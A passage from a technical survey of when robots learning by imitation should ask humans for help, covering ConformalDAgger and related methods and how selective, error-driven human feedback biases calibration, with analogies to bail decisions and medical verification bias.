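| ConformalDAgger | The width of an interval that labels keep updating during the episode |

Frequent requests for help take up the person's time and can also distort the actions the robot learns from. *HG-DAgger* warns that switching control back and forth can feel to the person like lag in the controls, and that people may change how they act in response.

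SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger use networks trained before the episode to decide when to start asking for help. They store any label that arrives during the episode for the next retraining, and the networks don't change until then. ConformalDAgger updates its interval as soon as a label arrives, so the label can affect whether the robot asks at the next step.

### One episode of ConformalDAgger

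Engineers first train a policy on demonstrations. Each deployment episode then runs as follows.

1. Reset the thresholds to a small starting value. Each component of the action has two, q_lo and q_hi, because the person's action may lie below or above the robot's.
2. At each step, let the policy propose an action a, and build the interval from a − q_lo to a + q_hi for each component.
3. Combine the widths of these intervals into one number, u, and ask the person for help if u is above a cut-off, τ.
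4. If the person acts, whether asked or not, treat their action as the label and update the thresholds by intermittent quantile tracking. If they don't, let the robot carry out its own action and leave the thresholds alone.
5. After the episode, add the labelled steps to the training data, retrain the policy and start again.

The width u depends only on the thresholds, which depend only on past labels. Unlike an ensemble's disagreement, it therefore doesn't vary with what the camera currently shows. ConformalDAgger can distinguish a bad stretch from a good one, but it can't identify a hard moment within a good stretch.

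### Combining requested and volunteered feedback

The update divides by p, so the robot needs the chance of a label from either source. Let p_h be the chance that the person volunteers one and p_r the chance that the robot asks. If the two are independent and people answer every request, a step goes unlabelled with probability (1 − p_h)(1 − p_r), which gives

p = p_h + p_r − p_h · p_r.

In simulation, Zhao and colleagues softened the cut-off so that p_r rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as u passes τ. With their settings of τ = 0.06 and p_h = 0.2, the formula gives these values.

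| Interval width u | p_r | p | Weight on a label (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.8% | 21.4% | 4.7 |
| 0.06 | 50% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 1.0 |

A label therefore has the most effect when the robot is confident. The simulated expert moves at most 0.01 per step in any direction, and the step size γ is 0.6 times the largest recent error. If that error is 0.01 and α is 0.1, an observed miss at the narrowest width in the table adds about 0.025 to a threshold, while a hit subtracts about 0.003. One such miss can more than triple a threshold of 0.01.

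### What happened when the simulated expert changed its mind

Zhao and colleagues tested this on the simulated cup-carrying robot over 15 episodes, each with two attempts at the task of up to 100 steps. They trained the first policy on ten noisy demonstrations and kept only the latest 300 labelled steps for retraining. From episode 5, the expert wanted the cup in a different place. At every step, the expert had a 20% chance of acting unasked.

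Before the change, the expert supplied about 20% of the actions, nearly all of them volunteered. In episode 5 the share rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger and about 30% with EnsembleDAgger. By the formula for p, ConformalDAgger was asking for help on about half of all steps and EnsembleDAgger on about one in eight. LazyDAgger took up even more of the expert's time than ConformalDAgger. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy was the closest to the expert's new behaviour.

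ConformalDAgger's miscoverage rate peaked at 0.4 and settled near 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled near 0.4. The comparison somewhat favors ConformalDAgger, because an ensemble's spread isn't designed to cover a changed preference. A rate of 0.2 is still twice the 10% target that Zhao and colleagues used in their other experiments. Short episodes probably explain part of that gap. The update rule may also contribute, since it applies the same α to q_lo and q_hi separately. If each side misses 10% of the time, the interval for that component misses 20% of the time.

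The advantage was smaller when the goal drifted in three stages, at episodes 5, 8 and 11. ConformalDAgger asked about as often as EnsembleDAgger at the first and last stages and more often at the middle one, though its miscoverage was lower throughout. When the expert never changed, all the methods stayed near the 20% volunteered rate and learned about equally well. ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger also did about equally well when the researchers changed only the robot's starting position.

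More feedback did not always help. When the expert volunteered actions on 90% of steps, every method adapted quickly to the new goal, but ConformalDAgger's miscoverage rose above its target when the expert did not change. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the frequent hits, which shrank the intervals too far for such short episodes.

They also ran a simulated assembly task, in which a robot threads a ring onto a peg, starting from 30 demonstrations. ConformalDAgger asked for help more often than the other methods and afterwards succeeded more often on its own, both with the peg in its usual place and with the peg moved. The initial policy was poor in both cases, so the extra questions were appropriate even when the peg had not moved. But those questions also provided more data, which makes it harder to tell how much of the benefit came from better timing.

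### The wiping task on a real arm

In the hardware test, a person taught a seven-joint arm to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard by giving 50 demonstrations by remote control, moving the sponge straight along the line. During deployment, the person switched to a zigzag. The arm ran the task 25 times before retraining, and each time the person took over, they kept control for 16 time steps.

With the straight-line expert, noise in the person's movements widened the interval a little, but never past τ. With the zigzag expert, the interval passed τ partway through the wipe, and requested help eventually totalled about 35 time steps. Requests from EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger rose only slightly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations varied little once the sponge was on the board, so the older signals stayed low where the person's strategy had changed. LazyDAgger requested help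 in a pattern similar to ConformalDAgger's, but not reliably in every episode, so it collected less data on the zigzag and learned it less well.

After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy produced a more distinct zigzag than the others, judging by the look of the paths. The study gives no success rate for the wiping, but it does show that the loop can run on a modern image-based policy with a person at the controls.

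### Setting the level at which the robot asks

The coverage guarantee does not determine how wide an interval is too wide. Zhao and colleagues set this threshold, τ, by hand so that the robot asked some questions, but not too many, before the change. At τ = 0.03, the robot asked 70–80% of the time in the first episode. ConformalDAgger adapted to the new goal for values from 0.03 to 0.15, while EnsembleDAgger missed the change entirely at 0.09. At 0.18 and above, ConformalDAgger could fail to register high uncertainty and had to rely on labels the human volunteered. The range that worked is fairly wide, but engineers facing a new task would have to find it without knowing what change to expect.

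Two later systems instead use observed results to set the uncertainty level at which the robot asks for help. In *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the robot shows its plan when it asks, and a teacher approves or corrects it. Each answer shows whether the robot would have failed at that level of uncertainty. The engineer picks a target such as *sensitivity*, the share of bad plans on which the robot asks. The system fits a curve for the chance of failure at each uncertainty level, uses it to estimate the outcomes of steps that nobody checked, and sets the cut-off to meet the target.

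ASkDAgger also asks at random on a fixed share of steps, so that the curve has some data at low uncertainty. With a sensitivity target of 90% and random questions on 20% of steps, the cut-off has to catch 87.5% of bad plans, and the random questions catch a fifth of the rest. Luijkx and colleagues found that the system tracked all nine targets they tested on a handwritten-digit task, from 10% to 90%, and held a 90% target on simulated tabletop tasks. However, the method has no coverage guarantee, and the accuracy of its guessed outcomes depends on the accuracy of the fitted curve.

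*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) aims to limit the task's failure rate directly. The robot looks up similar demonstrations in a memory as it works, and a small network predicts how far its next action will be from an expert's. If the predicted distance exceeds a cut-off, the robot asks for help. Before deployment, engineers run complete practice episodes at each of several cut-offs and count the failures. They accept a cut-off only if so few failures would be very unlikely had the true failure rate been the highest they can tolerate. Of the accepted cut-offs, they use the one at which the robot asks for help least often.

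The test is strict. Suppose the engineers tolerate a 20% failure rate, try ten cut-offs with 50 episodes each, and want at most a 10% chance of accepting any cut-off that fails more than 20% of the time. Each cut-off has to pass at the 1% level, which allows at most 3 failures in 50. Every cut-off needs its own episodes because asking for help at one step changes what happens afterwards, so the procedure takes 500 episodes with an expert on call.

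In simulation, the method reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of robot policy and task suite, and fell short by 1.1 percentage points in the other. A comparison using one of the three policies shows how much it helps to ask for help at the right time.

| How the robot asked | Average success | Steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
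| By the spread of its own action probabilities | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| By predicted distance from the expert | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Asking for help at random on half the steps improved results little, and on one suite it did slightly worse than never asking. But even the best rule needed the expert on half the steps, and on two-thirds of them in the longest tasks. The expert was another trained policy, which doesn't get tired as a person would. A person who had to help that often would save little effort compared with doing the whole task.

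The right kind of help also depends on why the robot is uncertain. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction to choose between carrying out the action, asking a question in words when the instruction is ambiguous, and asking for a physical correction when the policy can't do the task. The width of ConformalDAgger's interval can't distinguish an ambiguous instruction from a task the policy can't do.

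### Confident mistakes and the simulated volunteer

In all these tests of ConformalDAgger, the intermittent human feedback came at random times, not when a person chose to step in. The simulated expert intervened unasked with a fixed probability, and on the real arm the interface prompted the person at random 20% of the time. The experiments therefore test how the robot responds to labels, but not whether people would supply them at the right moments or at a rate the robot could determine.

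The coin flip also masked a circularity in the method. The robot asks for help when its interval is wide, but only labels can widen the interval, so under this rule a robot that is confident but wrong won't ask for the labels it needs.

Suppose the cup-carrying arm asks for a label whenever q is above 2 cm, and the user gives no labels unless asked. If q starts at 2.4 cm, the robot asks at every step and always gets a label, so p is 1. With γ at 0.05 cm and α at 0.1, each hit lowers q by 0.005 cm. After 80 hits in a row, q reaches 2 cm and the robot stops asking, so it gets no more labels and q can never change again. If the user then wants the cup on another shelf, the robot will keep using the old shelf with the same confidence. Even if the user's preference doesn't change, a lucky run of hits could leave q stuck below the value that gives 90% coverage.

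p is zero whenever the interval is narrow, but the coverage bound requires p to stay above some positive minimum. The softened cut-off in the simulations keeps p above zero, but with Zhao and colleagues' settings the chance of asking at zero width is only 0.25%, or once in 400 steps. The hardware version used a hard cut-off, so once the interval was narrow, the policy received feedback only if a person volunteered it.

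If users volunteer labels on 20% of steps, a label arrives after five steps on average, which is why the simulated robot detected the new goal so quickly. At 1%, the average wait is 100 steps, and 37% of 100-step attempts would end without a label. Real users might react faster to an obvious mistake and never report a subtle one.

Skalse and colleagues' theory accounts for the fact that their systems get a label only when they pass a case on. They model the choice of whether to pass a case on as a game in which the system must weigh the downside of each query against what it would learn.

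Another approach is to learn when people would step in. Cai et al. (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a network to imitate human interventions and use it to decide when to ask for help. They report a 40% improvement over *ThriftyDAgger* in the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency. Such a network could catch mistakes that the policy makes confidently, if people had corrected similar ones before. However, Cai et al. tested it without real people, so it learned from simulated interventions.

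Random questions are a more direct remedy, because they reach steps on which the robot is confident. ASkDAgger includes them, and when it retrains, it gives the highest priority to failures at low uncertainty. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) separates asking for help with a label from asking in order to update the calibration. Its system labels cells in images of tissue. If a cell's prediction set contains at most one type, the system accepts the result without review. Otherwise, a pathologist chooses from the set. Experts always check a random 10% of cells, and only those checks update the calibration, so choosing uncertain cells for review can't bias the system's estimate of its own errors.

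In their tests, up to 70% of cells skipped review while wrong automatic labels stayed below the 10% target. That target is a share of all cells, including those sent to an expert, so if 70% skip review, the guarantee allows about 14% of the accepted labels to be wrong.

### What retraining does to the guarantee

ConformalDAgger retrains the policy after every episode, which changes all of its future errors. Retraining alone doesn't invalidate the online bound, because the bound holds for any sequence of scores.

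Resetting the thresholds before each episode is a bigger problem. For episodes of 200 steps, with scores between 0 and 1, γ = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the average miscoverage rate in one episode can differ from the target by up to 0.075. If the thresholds carried over, this limit would fall to 0.005 over 15 episodes. With resets, the robot can repeat the same early mistakes in every episode, so the limit stays at 0.075 however many episodes follow. The starting value of 0.01 is also small, so the robot begins each episode confident even if the last one ended badly.

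Resetting the thresholds after retraining can still make sense, because the existing ones describe the old policy's errors. If the new policy is much better, the robot will ask many needless questions while those thresholds shrink. Luijkx and colleagues adjust more gradually, using only a recent window of the teacher's answers and shifting the older uncertainty values to follow the trend across retrainings.

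Liu and colleagues instead repeat their calibration with fresh episodes each time the robot adds corrections to its memory. They prove that if these episodes resemble the deployment that follows, then with high probability the failure rate stays within its limit in every round. In their simulations, the robot succeeded more and asked for help less as its memory grew. The cut-off also changed from round to round, so reusing an old one would not have been safe.

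Recalibrating the cut-off after each retraining can prevent the robot from asking for help less often as it improves. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) describes a method that requests labels for states far from any the expert has already labelled. The method sets the cut-off so that a chosen share of the initial policy's states would count as new. Recalibrating after each retraining would make the same share count as new every time, so the method calibrates once and keeps the cut-off.

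On a simulated balancing task, Firouzkouhi and colleagues set that share to 93%, yet over all of training the robot asked about only 3.4% as many states as DAgger did. They therefore describe the chosen share as a setting to tune, not a guarantee. Their rule also assumes that the expert's old labels are still right. If the user changes their mind about where the cup belongs, every state on the way to the old shelf still looks familiar, so the robot doesn't ask.

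## How feedback that depends on errors distorts the calibration

Zhao and colleagues' coverage bound assumes that, for a given input, a label is as likely to arrive after a hit as after a miss. This assumption fails when a user corrects mistakes but ignores good work, and the threshold then usually settles at a value that gives the wrong miscoverage rate.

### Where the threshold settles

Let p_miss be the chance that a miss receives a label and p_hit the chance that a hit does. The engineers don't know that these differ, so they use a single p for both. An observed miss then raises the threshold by (γ/p)(1 − α), and an observed hit lowers it by (γ/p)α. If the sets miss on a share e of steps, the average change per step is

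(γ/p) · [e · p_miss · (1 − α) − (1 − e) · p_hit · α].

The threshold stops drifting when the bracket equals zero, which happens when

e/(1 − e) = [α/(1 − α)] · (p_hit/p_miss).

The assumed p drops out because it affects how fast the threshold moves but not where it ends up. Measuring the overall label rate more accurately therefore doesn't help, since only the ratio of p_hit to p_miss matters.

The table shows this for the cup-carrying arm at α = 0.1, where the correct threshold is 2.4 cm, assuming that the share of scores above a given value falls tenfold with every further 2.4 cm.

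| Who gets more labels | True miscoverage rate | Threshold | Misses among labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, five times as likely | 2.2% | 4.0 cm | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 2.4 cm | 10% |
| Hits, five times as likely | 35.7% | 1.1 cm | 10% |

The last column is the same in every row because the update keeps moving the threshold until a tenth of the *labelled* steps are misses. Suppose users label 50% of hits and 10% of misses. Once the threshold settles, 10,000 steps include about 3,570 misses, but only about 357 of them appear in the log, among roughly 3,570 labels. An engineer who checks the log will see the target miss rate of 10%, although the actual rate is about 36%.

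Sets that are too wide also make the robot ask for help too often. Suppose it asks for a label whenever q is above 3 cm, and the user answers every request. It would not ask at the correct threshold of 2.4 cm, but volunteered corrections push q up towards 4.0 cm. Once q passes 3 cm, the robot asks at every step, so hits and misses are equally likely to get labels and q comes back down. q then hovers around 3 cm. Suppose also that users volunteer labels on 50% of misses and 10% of hits, the engineers assume p = 0.12 between requests, and the step size is small. The upward and downward drifts in q then balance when the robot asks on about three steps in four.

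The robot's requests therefore limit the damage when misses get more labels than hits, but they make more work for the user. They don't help when hits get more labels than misses, because q falls towards 1.1 cm and the robot never asks.

The ratio of five is also a simplification, because a miss depends on a threshold that the user never sees, while people react to how wrong the action looks. Suppose the user labels half of the steps on which the arm is more than 1 cm off and a tenth of the others. Some hits are also more than 1 cm off, so p_hit is about 24% where the threshold settles, and e is 5.1% instead of 2.2%. In general, the threshold settles at the value that 90% of the labelled scores don't exceed, whatever people's reasons for labelling them.

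### Feedback on errors alone

Some users give feedback only when the set has missed, which makes p_hit zero. Every label then raises the threshold, and nothing lowers it. With the 0.225 cm steps used earlier, 34 reported misses raise the arm's threshold from 2.4 cm to just over 10 cm. The threshold rises more slowly as misses become rarer, but it stops only when it reaches the largest possible score. At that point the miscoverage rate is zero, but the sets are useless because they contain every position.

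A user who only clicks approval has the opposite effect. Each approval lowers the threshold until the sets contain nothing worth approving. The labels then stop, and the threshold stays there. Both extremes are easy to spot because the log contains only one kind of outcome.

### Counting silence as agreement

Engineers can try to avoid the endless climb by treating silence as approval. They set err to 1 if the user flags an error and to 0 otherwise, then run the ordinary full-feedback update as if every step had a label.

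If users flag a share r of the misses, the average recorded error is r · e. The update stops drifting when this equals α, so the true miscoverage rate settles at

e = α/r.

With a 10% target, the true miss rate is 20% when r = 0.5 and 40% when r = 0.25. If r is below α, the threshold keeps falling, because users would flag fewer than a tenth of steps even if the sets missed at every step.

The same user can therefore cause opposite failures, depending on how the update treats silence. If a user flags half of the misses and never comments otherwise, skipping silent steps makes the sets as wide as possible, while counting silence as a hit makes them miss twice as often as intended. The second failure is more dangerous because the system looks confident and its users seem content.

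The formula also underestimates e if r is measured at the old threshold. As the threshold falls, the new misses are the mildest ones, which people are least likely to notice. Suppose the user flags half of the steps on which the arm is more than 2.4 cm off and none of the others. At a threshold of 2.4 cm, r is 0.5 and the formula predicts that e will settle at 20%. But lowering the threshold adds only misses that the user never flags, so the flag rate stays at 5% of steps, never reaching 10%, and the threshold falls to its minimum.

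Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called *positive-unlabelled learning*. Some of the positive cases, here the errors, have labels, and the rest of the data is a mixture of unlabelled positives and negatives. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes models in which the chance that a positive case gets a label depends on its features. For example, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on their finances and the severity of their symptoms. Treating every step without feedback as a hit would be the same mistake as assuming that everyone who doesn't see a doctor is healthy.

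### Stated confidence that looks wrong when it is right

Feedback distorts confidence estimates when users rate failures more often than successes. Suppose a coding agent completes 10,000 tasks, reports 90% confidence on each and succeeds on 9,000. Users rate 2% of the successes and 20% of the failures, which produces 180 good ratings and 200 bad ones. The agent's accuracy on the rated tasks is 47%, so its expected calibration error appears to be 0.43, even though its confidence is perfectly calibrated across all tasks. If an engineer lowered the reported confidence to 47%, the agent would become underconfident by 43 percentage points.

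The true odds of success are 9 to 1, but people rate successes only 2/20 as often as failures, so the odds among rated cases are 0.9 to 1. The resulting error in the estimated accuracy varies with the true accuracy, so subtracting a constant can't correct it.

| True accuracy | Accuracy among rated tasks | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 8 |
| 90% | 47% | 43 |
| 75% | 23% | 52 |
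| 50% | 9% | 41 |

If the chance that work gets rated depends only on whether it succeeded, the rows stay in the same order. The ratings can still show whether higher confidence goes with better work, even though they give a badly wrong estimate of how often the work succeeds.

Gaps of this size may be realistic. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed language-model system whose raw feedback implied a quality of 34%, against 83% after correction. If a single ratio of response rates explained the whole difference, dissatisfied users would have been about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The 83% is itself an estimate, from an earlier publication of the method the paper develops, so it is weaker evidence than a full set of checked answers. In the paper's simulations, where every answer had a reference score, the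 average simulated rating was 25 to 43 percentage points away from the true quality.

### Why weighting and more feedback don't repair it

Inverse-probability weighting can't separate hits from misses that look the same in the log.

Suppose 1,000 steps have identical records and 100 of them are misses. Users label 40% of the misses and 10% of the hits, so the log contains 40 labeled misses and 90 labeled hits. Since 130 of the 1,000 steps have labels, p, the probability of a label given the input, is 0.13. Dividing both counts by 0.13 gives about 308 misses and 692 hits. The total is correct, but the estimated miscoverage rate is 31%, the same as before weighting, while the true rate is 10%. The right weights would be 1/0.4 for misses and 1/0.1 for hits, but those two labeling rates can't be determined from a log of inputs and label arrivals.

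The coding agent's ratings have the same problem. The 180 good ratings and 200 bad ones would fit an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks if users rate 2% of successes and 20% of failures. They would fit equally well if the agent succeeds on 47% and users rate 3.8% of everything, or if it succeeds on 10% and users rate 18% of successes and 2.2% of failures. Morandi and Viswanathan describe such a family of explanations within each topic users ask about. Choosing among them requires information from outside the ratings, such as how often satisfied users respond.

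Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't help either. The usual 95% confidence interval for the agent's accuracy runs from about 42% to 52% with 380 ratings, and from about 46% to 49% with 3,800. Both exclude the true value of 90%, and the narrower interval makes the wrong estimate look more certain. A more prominent rating button might double the response rates for both successes and failures, but their ratio would stay the same, and so would the estimated accuracy. Even if users rated every failure and one success in ten, the apparent accuracy would still be 47%.

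Weighting can fail even when engineers have recorded everything relevant. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections for biased samples often can't handle outcomes hidden by past decisions, even without unobserved variables. This can happen when some kinds of cases never get a label, because their p is zero and no weight on the other labels can make up for them.

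### How the policy changes its own feedback

So far the response rates have been fixed, but the policy's behaviour affects what users see and therefore what they label. Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 steps. Half of the errors are obvious, such as a program that crashes, and users flag 80% of those. The other half are subtle, such as a rounding mistake, and users flag 10%. In total, users flag 450 of the 1,000 errors.

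The engineers retrain the agent on the flagged errors, which removes four-fifths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The agent now makes 600 errors, and users flag 130 of them. Reported errors have fallen by 71%, but actual errors have fallen by only 40%. Users now flag 22% of errors, down from 45%, so any correction based on the old share is out of date. If the engineers count silence as agreement and the misses have the same mix of obvious and subtle errors, a 10% target gave a true miss rate of about 22% before retraining and gives about 46% after it.

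The loop can also cut off evidence. If a robot becomes so cautious about glasses that it always leaves them for the user, nobody sees how it would have handled one. It then gets no label that could lower its uncertainty, even if it has since learned to carry glasses safely.

The lending loop mentioned earlier has the same gap, because a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows analytically that naive solutions to this problem don't guarantee fairness over time. Its framework instead predicts the missing outcomes with a model and accounts for the bias in those predictions. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the underlying difficulty as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

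### The selective labels problem

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) addresses settings in which people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. In the standard example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail before trial, and only released defendants can fail to return to court. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 7 of those 70 fail to appear, a rate of 10%. If 9 of the 30 detained defendants would also have failed to appear, the rate for all 100 would be 16%. A prediction tool that forecast 10% would look accurate if it were tested only on the released group.

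Judges also see things that the record leaves out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Two defendants with identical files may therefore differ in risk, and the judge may release only the safer one. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) makes the same point about loan applicants, whose decision to accept an offer may depend on private information. Ignoring such information makes predictions inaccurate and evaluations misleading.

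The 2017 paper's solution, called *contraction*, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 of 100 from a similar group. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 10 that the algorithm considers riskiest, and count the failures among the remaining 80. This lets them compare the algorithm with the stricter judge at the same release rate. Every defendant in the count was released, so nobody has to guess what a detained person would have done.

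The comparison depends on the judges handling similar cases. That is plausible where courts assign cases roughly at random, but users of a coding agent choose their own tasks. Someone who labels almost every edit may also give the agent harder work, so their labels can't simply substitute for those of less attentive users.

Where no such comparison exists, the data may support only a range of answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports ranges for the case in which the decision-maker sees information that isn't in the record. To get a single answer, it assumes that labels are missing at random given the recorded variables and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Without any assumptions, the range can be very wide. The coding agent with 180 good and 200 bad ratings could have an accuracy anywhere from 1.8% to 98%,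 because its 9,620 unrated tasks could all be failures or all be successes.

Volunteered feedback can be even more selective than a bail decision, because a judge has to guess at the outcome, while a user who corrects a robot has often just watched the mistake happen. The bias also usually runs in the opposite direction, since judges try to release people who will succeed, whereas users tend to report failures.

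### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers faced a closely related problem when evaluating diagnostic tests. They measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a more reliable *reference standard*, such as a biopsy. But doctors often perform the biopsy only if the first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening, in which doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood level of a certain protein is above a cut-off, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer.

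Researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. It was once common in published work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

If doctors verify only positive results, the test's *sensitivity*, the share of sick people it catches, looks too high because nobody finds the sick people it missed. Its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears, looks too low, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. The test's *predictive values* are the chances that someone with a positive result is sick and that someone with a negative result is healthy. These, however, remain unbiased if verification depends only on the test result, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*.

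This distinction matters for calibration, which also concerns the chance of an outcome given a reported result. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 plans, of which 100 are bad, and marks 200 as uncertain, including 60 of the bad ones. In one arrangement, a reviewer checks all the uncertain plans and a random 5% of the rest. In another, users volunteer labels on half of the bad plans and a tenth of the good ones, whether or not the robot was uncertain.

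| | Truth | Reviewer follows the robot's uncertainty | Users respond to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans marked uncertain | 60% | 97% | 60% |
| Good plans not marked uncertain | 84% | 21% | 84% |
| Failure rate of uncertain plans | 30% | 30% | 68% |
| Failure rate of other plans | 5% | 5% | 21% |

Engineers can calibrate directly from the reviewer's labels, because these give the right failure rate at each level of uncertainty. But the same labels give far too high an estimate of the share of bad plans the robot catches. The users' labels give an accurate estimate of that share but badly wrong failure rates, so a correction designed for one source of labels would fail for the other.

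A standard medical correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that whether a case is verified depends only on its test result. A small study of kidney transplants, *Diagnostic Performance of 99mTc-MAG3 Renal Scintigraphy for Acute Tubular Necrosis*, shows how the correction works. Scans indicated a type of kidney damage in 31 transplants but not in 11 others. Biopsies of 17 of the 31 confirmed the damage in 14, and biopsies of 8 of the 11 found it in one. Among the biopsied transplants, the scan therefore detected 14 of 15 damaged kidneys, a sensitivity of 93.3%.

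The correction scales each group up to its full size. It turns the 14 detected cases into 14 × 31/17 = 25.5 and the missed one into 1 × 11/8 = 1.4, for a corrected sensitivity of 94.9%. The study also calculated the range of possible results, from the scan being wrong about all 17 transplants without biopsies to its being right about all of them. Sensitivity could be anywhere from 77.8% to 96.6%, and specificity from 29.2% to 76.9%. The correction barely changed the sensitivity, but that is reassuring only if the scan result was the sole reason for a biopsy. The estimate also rests on a single missed case. If the biopsies had found no missed cases, the corrected number would also have been zero.

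Doctors often consider other signs of illness. De Groot and colleagues warn that if those signs affect who gets a biopsy, the predictive values become biased as well. Corrections can account only for the signs that doctors recorded.

De Groot and colleagues also describe a medical counterpart to counting silence as agreement. In a study of a bedside test for elbow fractures, patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray, while those who tested negative got a follow-up phone call after 7 to 10 days. If the call raised no concerns, researchers recorded no fracture, although a call can miss fractures that an X-ray would find. However, 181 patients who tested negative had X-rays, contrary to the study plan. When de Groot and colleagues used those to estimate what X-rays would have found in the whole group, the chance that a negative result was correct fell below the 97% that the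 test needed to be useful for ruling out a fracture.

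## When people intervene, and how to estimate the chance that they will

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers set the observation probability p themselves. In deployment, engineers have to estimate p from how the system's human supervisors behave, so they need to know what makes those supervisors intervene.

### People take over robots that have stopped making progress

Simulated supervisors in robotics research often step in at random, or whenever the robot's current action is bad enough. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules with the behaviour of real people. Eight people who had controlled robots remotely before each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned. The 24 runs lasted about 200,000 time steps in total, and a person was in control for roughly 40,000 of them.

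The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate V, the value of the robot's situation at each moment. V depends on how many more steps a good policy would need to reach the goal. If each remaining step multiplies V by 0.99, V is 0.61 for a robot 50 steps from the goal and 0.67 for a robot 40 steps away.

The quality of the robot's current action, compared with the best one available, was nearly the same whether or not people took over. The difference lay in the preceding steps, because takeovers tended to follow stretches in which V had levelled off or fallen. The researchers therefore modelled the chance of a takeover as

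p = p_stall if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and p = p_move otherwise.

Here δ is the smallest gain that counts as progress. A robot that gets from 50 steps away to 40 in ten steps gains 0.06, while one that fumbles with the object gains nothing. With k = 10 and δ = 0.02, only the second robot counts as stalled. The researchers tried every k from 1 to 32, with δ between −0.5 and 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted takeovers across all participants and tasks. They then compared three ways of predicting takeovers.

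| Predict a takeover when | Predictions that were right | Takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw says so, at people's actual rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The current action is bad | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

These figures imply that the robot had stalled on about 29% of steps, and that people took over on 17.5% of those and 4.6% of the rest. The rule predicts individual takeovers poorly, since more than four in five stalled steps led to no takeover. But weighting the labels requires only the two probabilities. These differ by a factor of almost four, so a label from a step with good progress should count almost four times as much as one from a stalled step.

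The finding is encouraging for calibration because engineers can log progress but not the error of an unlabelled action. If takeovers depended only on progress, labels would be missing at random once progress was logged. However, the study's instructions may have encouraged this pattern, since participants were there to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress. Bad actions also predicted takeovers better than chance, so some dependence on the current error may remain. A robot in a new kitchen also has no reference policy to supply V, so its engineers would need a substitute, such as the distance between the cup and the shelf.

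Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested whether comparing learning algorithms under the progress rule leads to the same conclusions as comparing them under real supervisors. Four people supervised six algorithms on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They then repeated the training with three kinds of simulated supervisor. The one that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking as the people did (a Spearman rank correlation of 1.0), and the other two agreed less well. A random ordering of six algorithms has a 1 in 720 chance of matching. But a ranking can match even if the simulated takeovers are much too frequent or too rare, so this test doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate.

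The corrections were often poor. After a person's corrective action, the remaining route to the goal was on average 3.16 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times in ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal, and the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. Some people may have been following a different but workable plan, such as grasping the object from the other side. So a takeover is better evidence that the robot was stuck than that its last action was wrong. The learning method in *Q-OIL* therefore uses corrections as hints about where to explore, not as examples to copy exactly.

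### Expected benefit and effort

All participants in that study had a controller in hand and nothing valuable to lose, so it can't show how effort and stakes affect p. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models both. In its example, a robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to step in than if the jar were plastic, because a mistake would do more damage.

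In the model, the person compares the value of the action they would take with the value of what they expect the robot to do. The difference is the expected benefit of stepping in, and c is the effort it takes:

p = Φ(benefit − c),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The full model averages this over the actions the person might choose. Suppose c is 1. If the benefit is 2 for the glass jar, p is Φ(1), or 84%. If it is 0.5 for the plastic one, p is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. If the person has to walk over from another room and c rises to 3, p for the glass jar drops to 16%.

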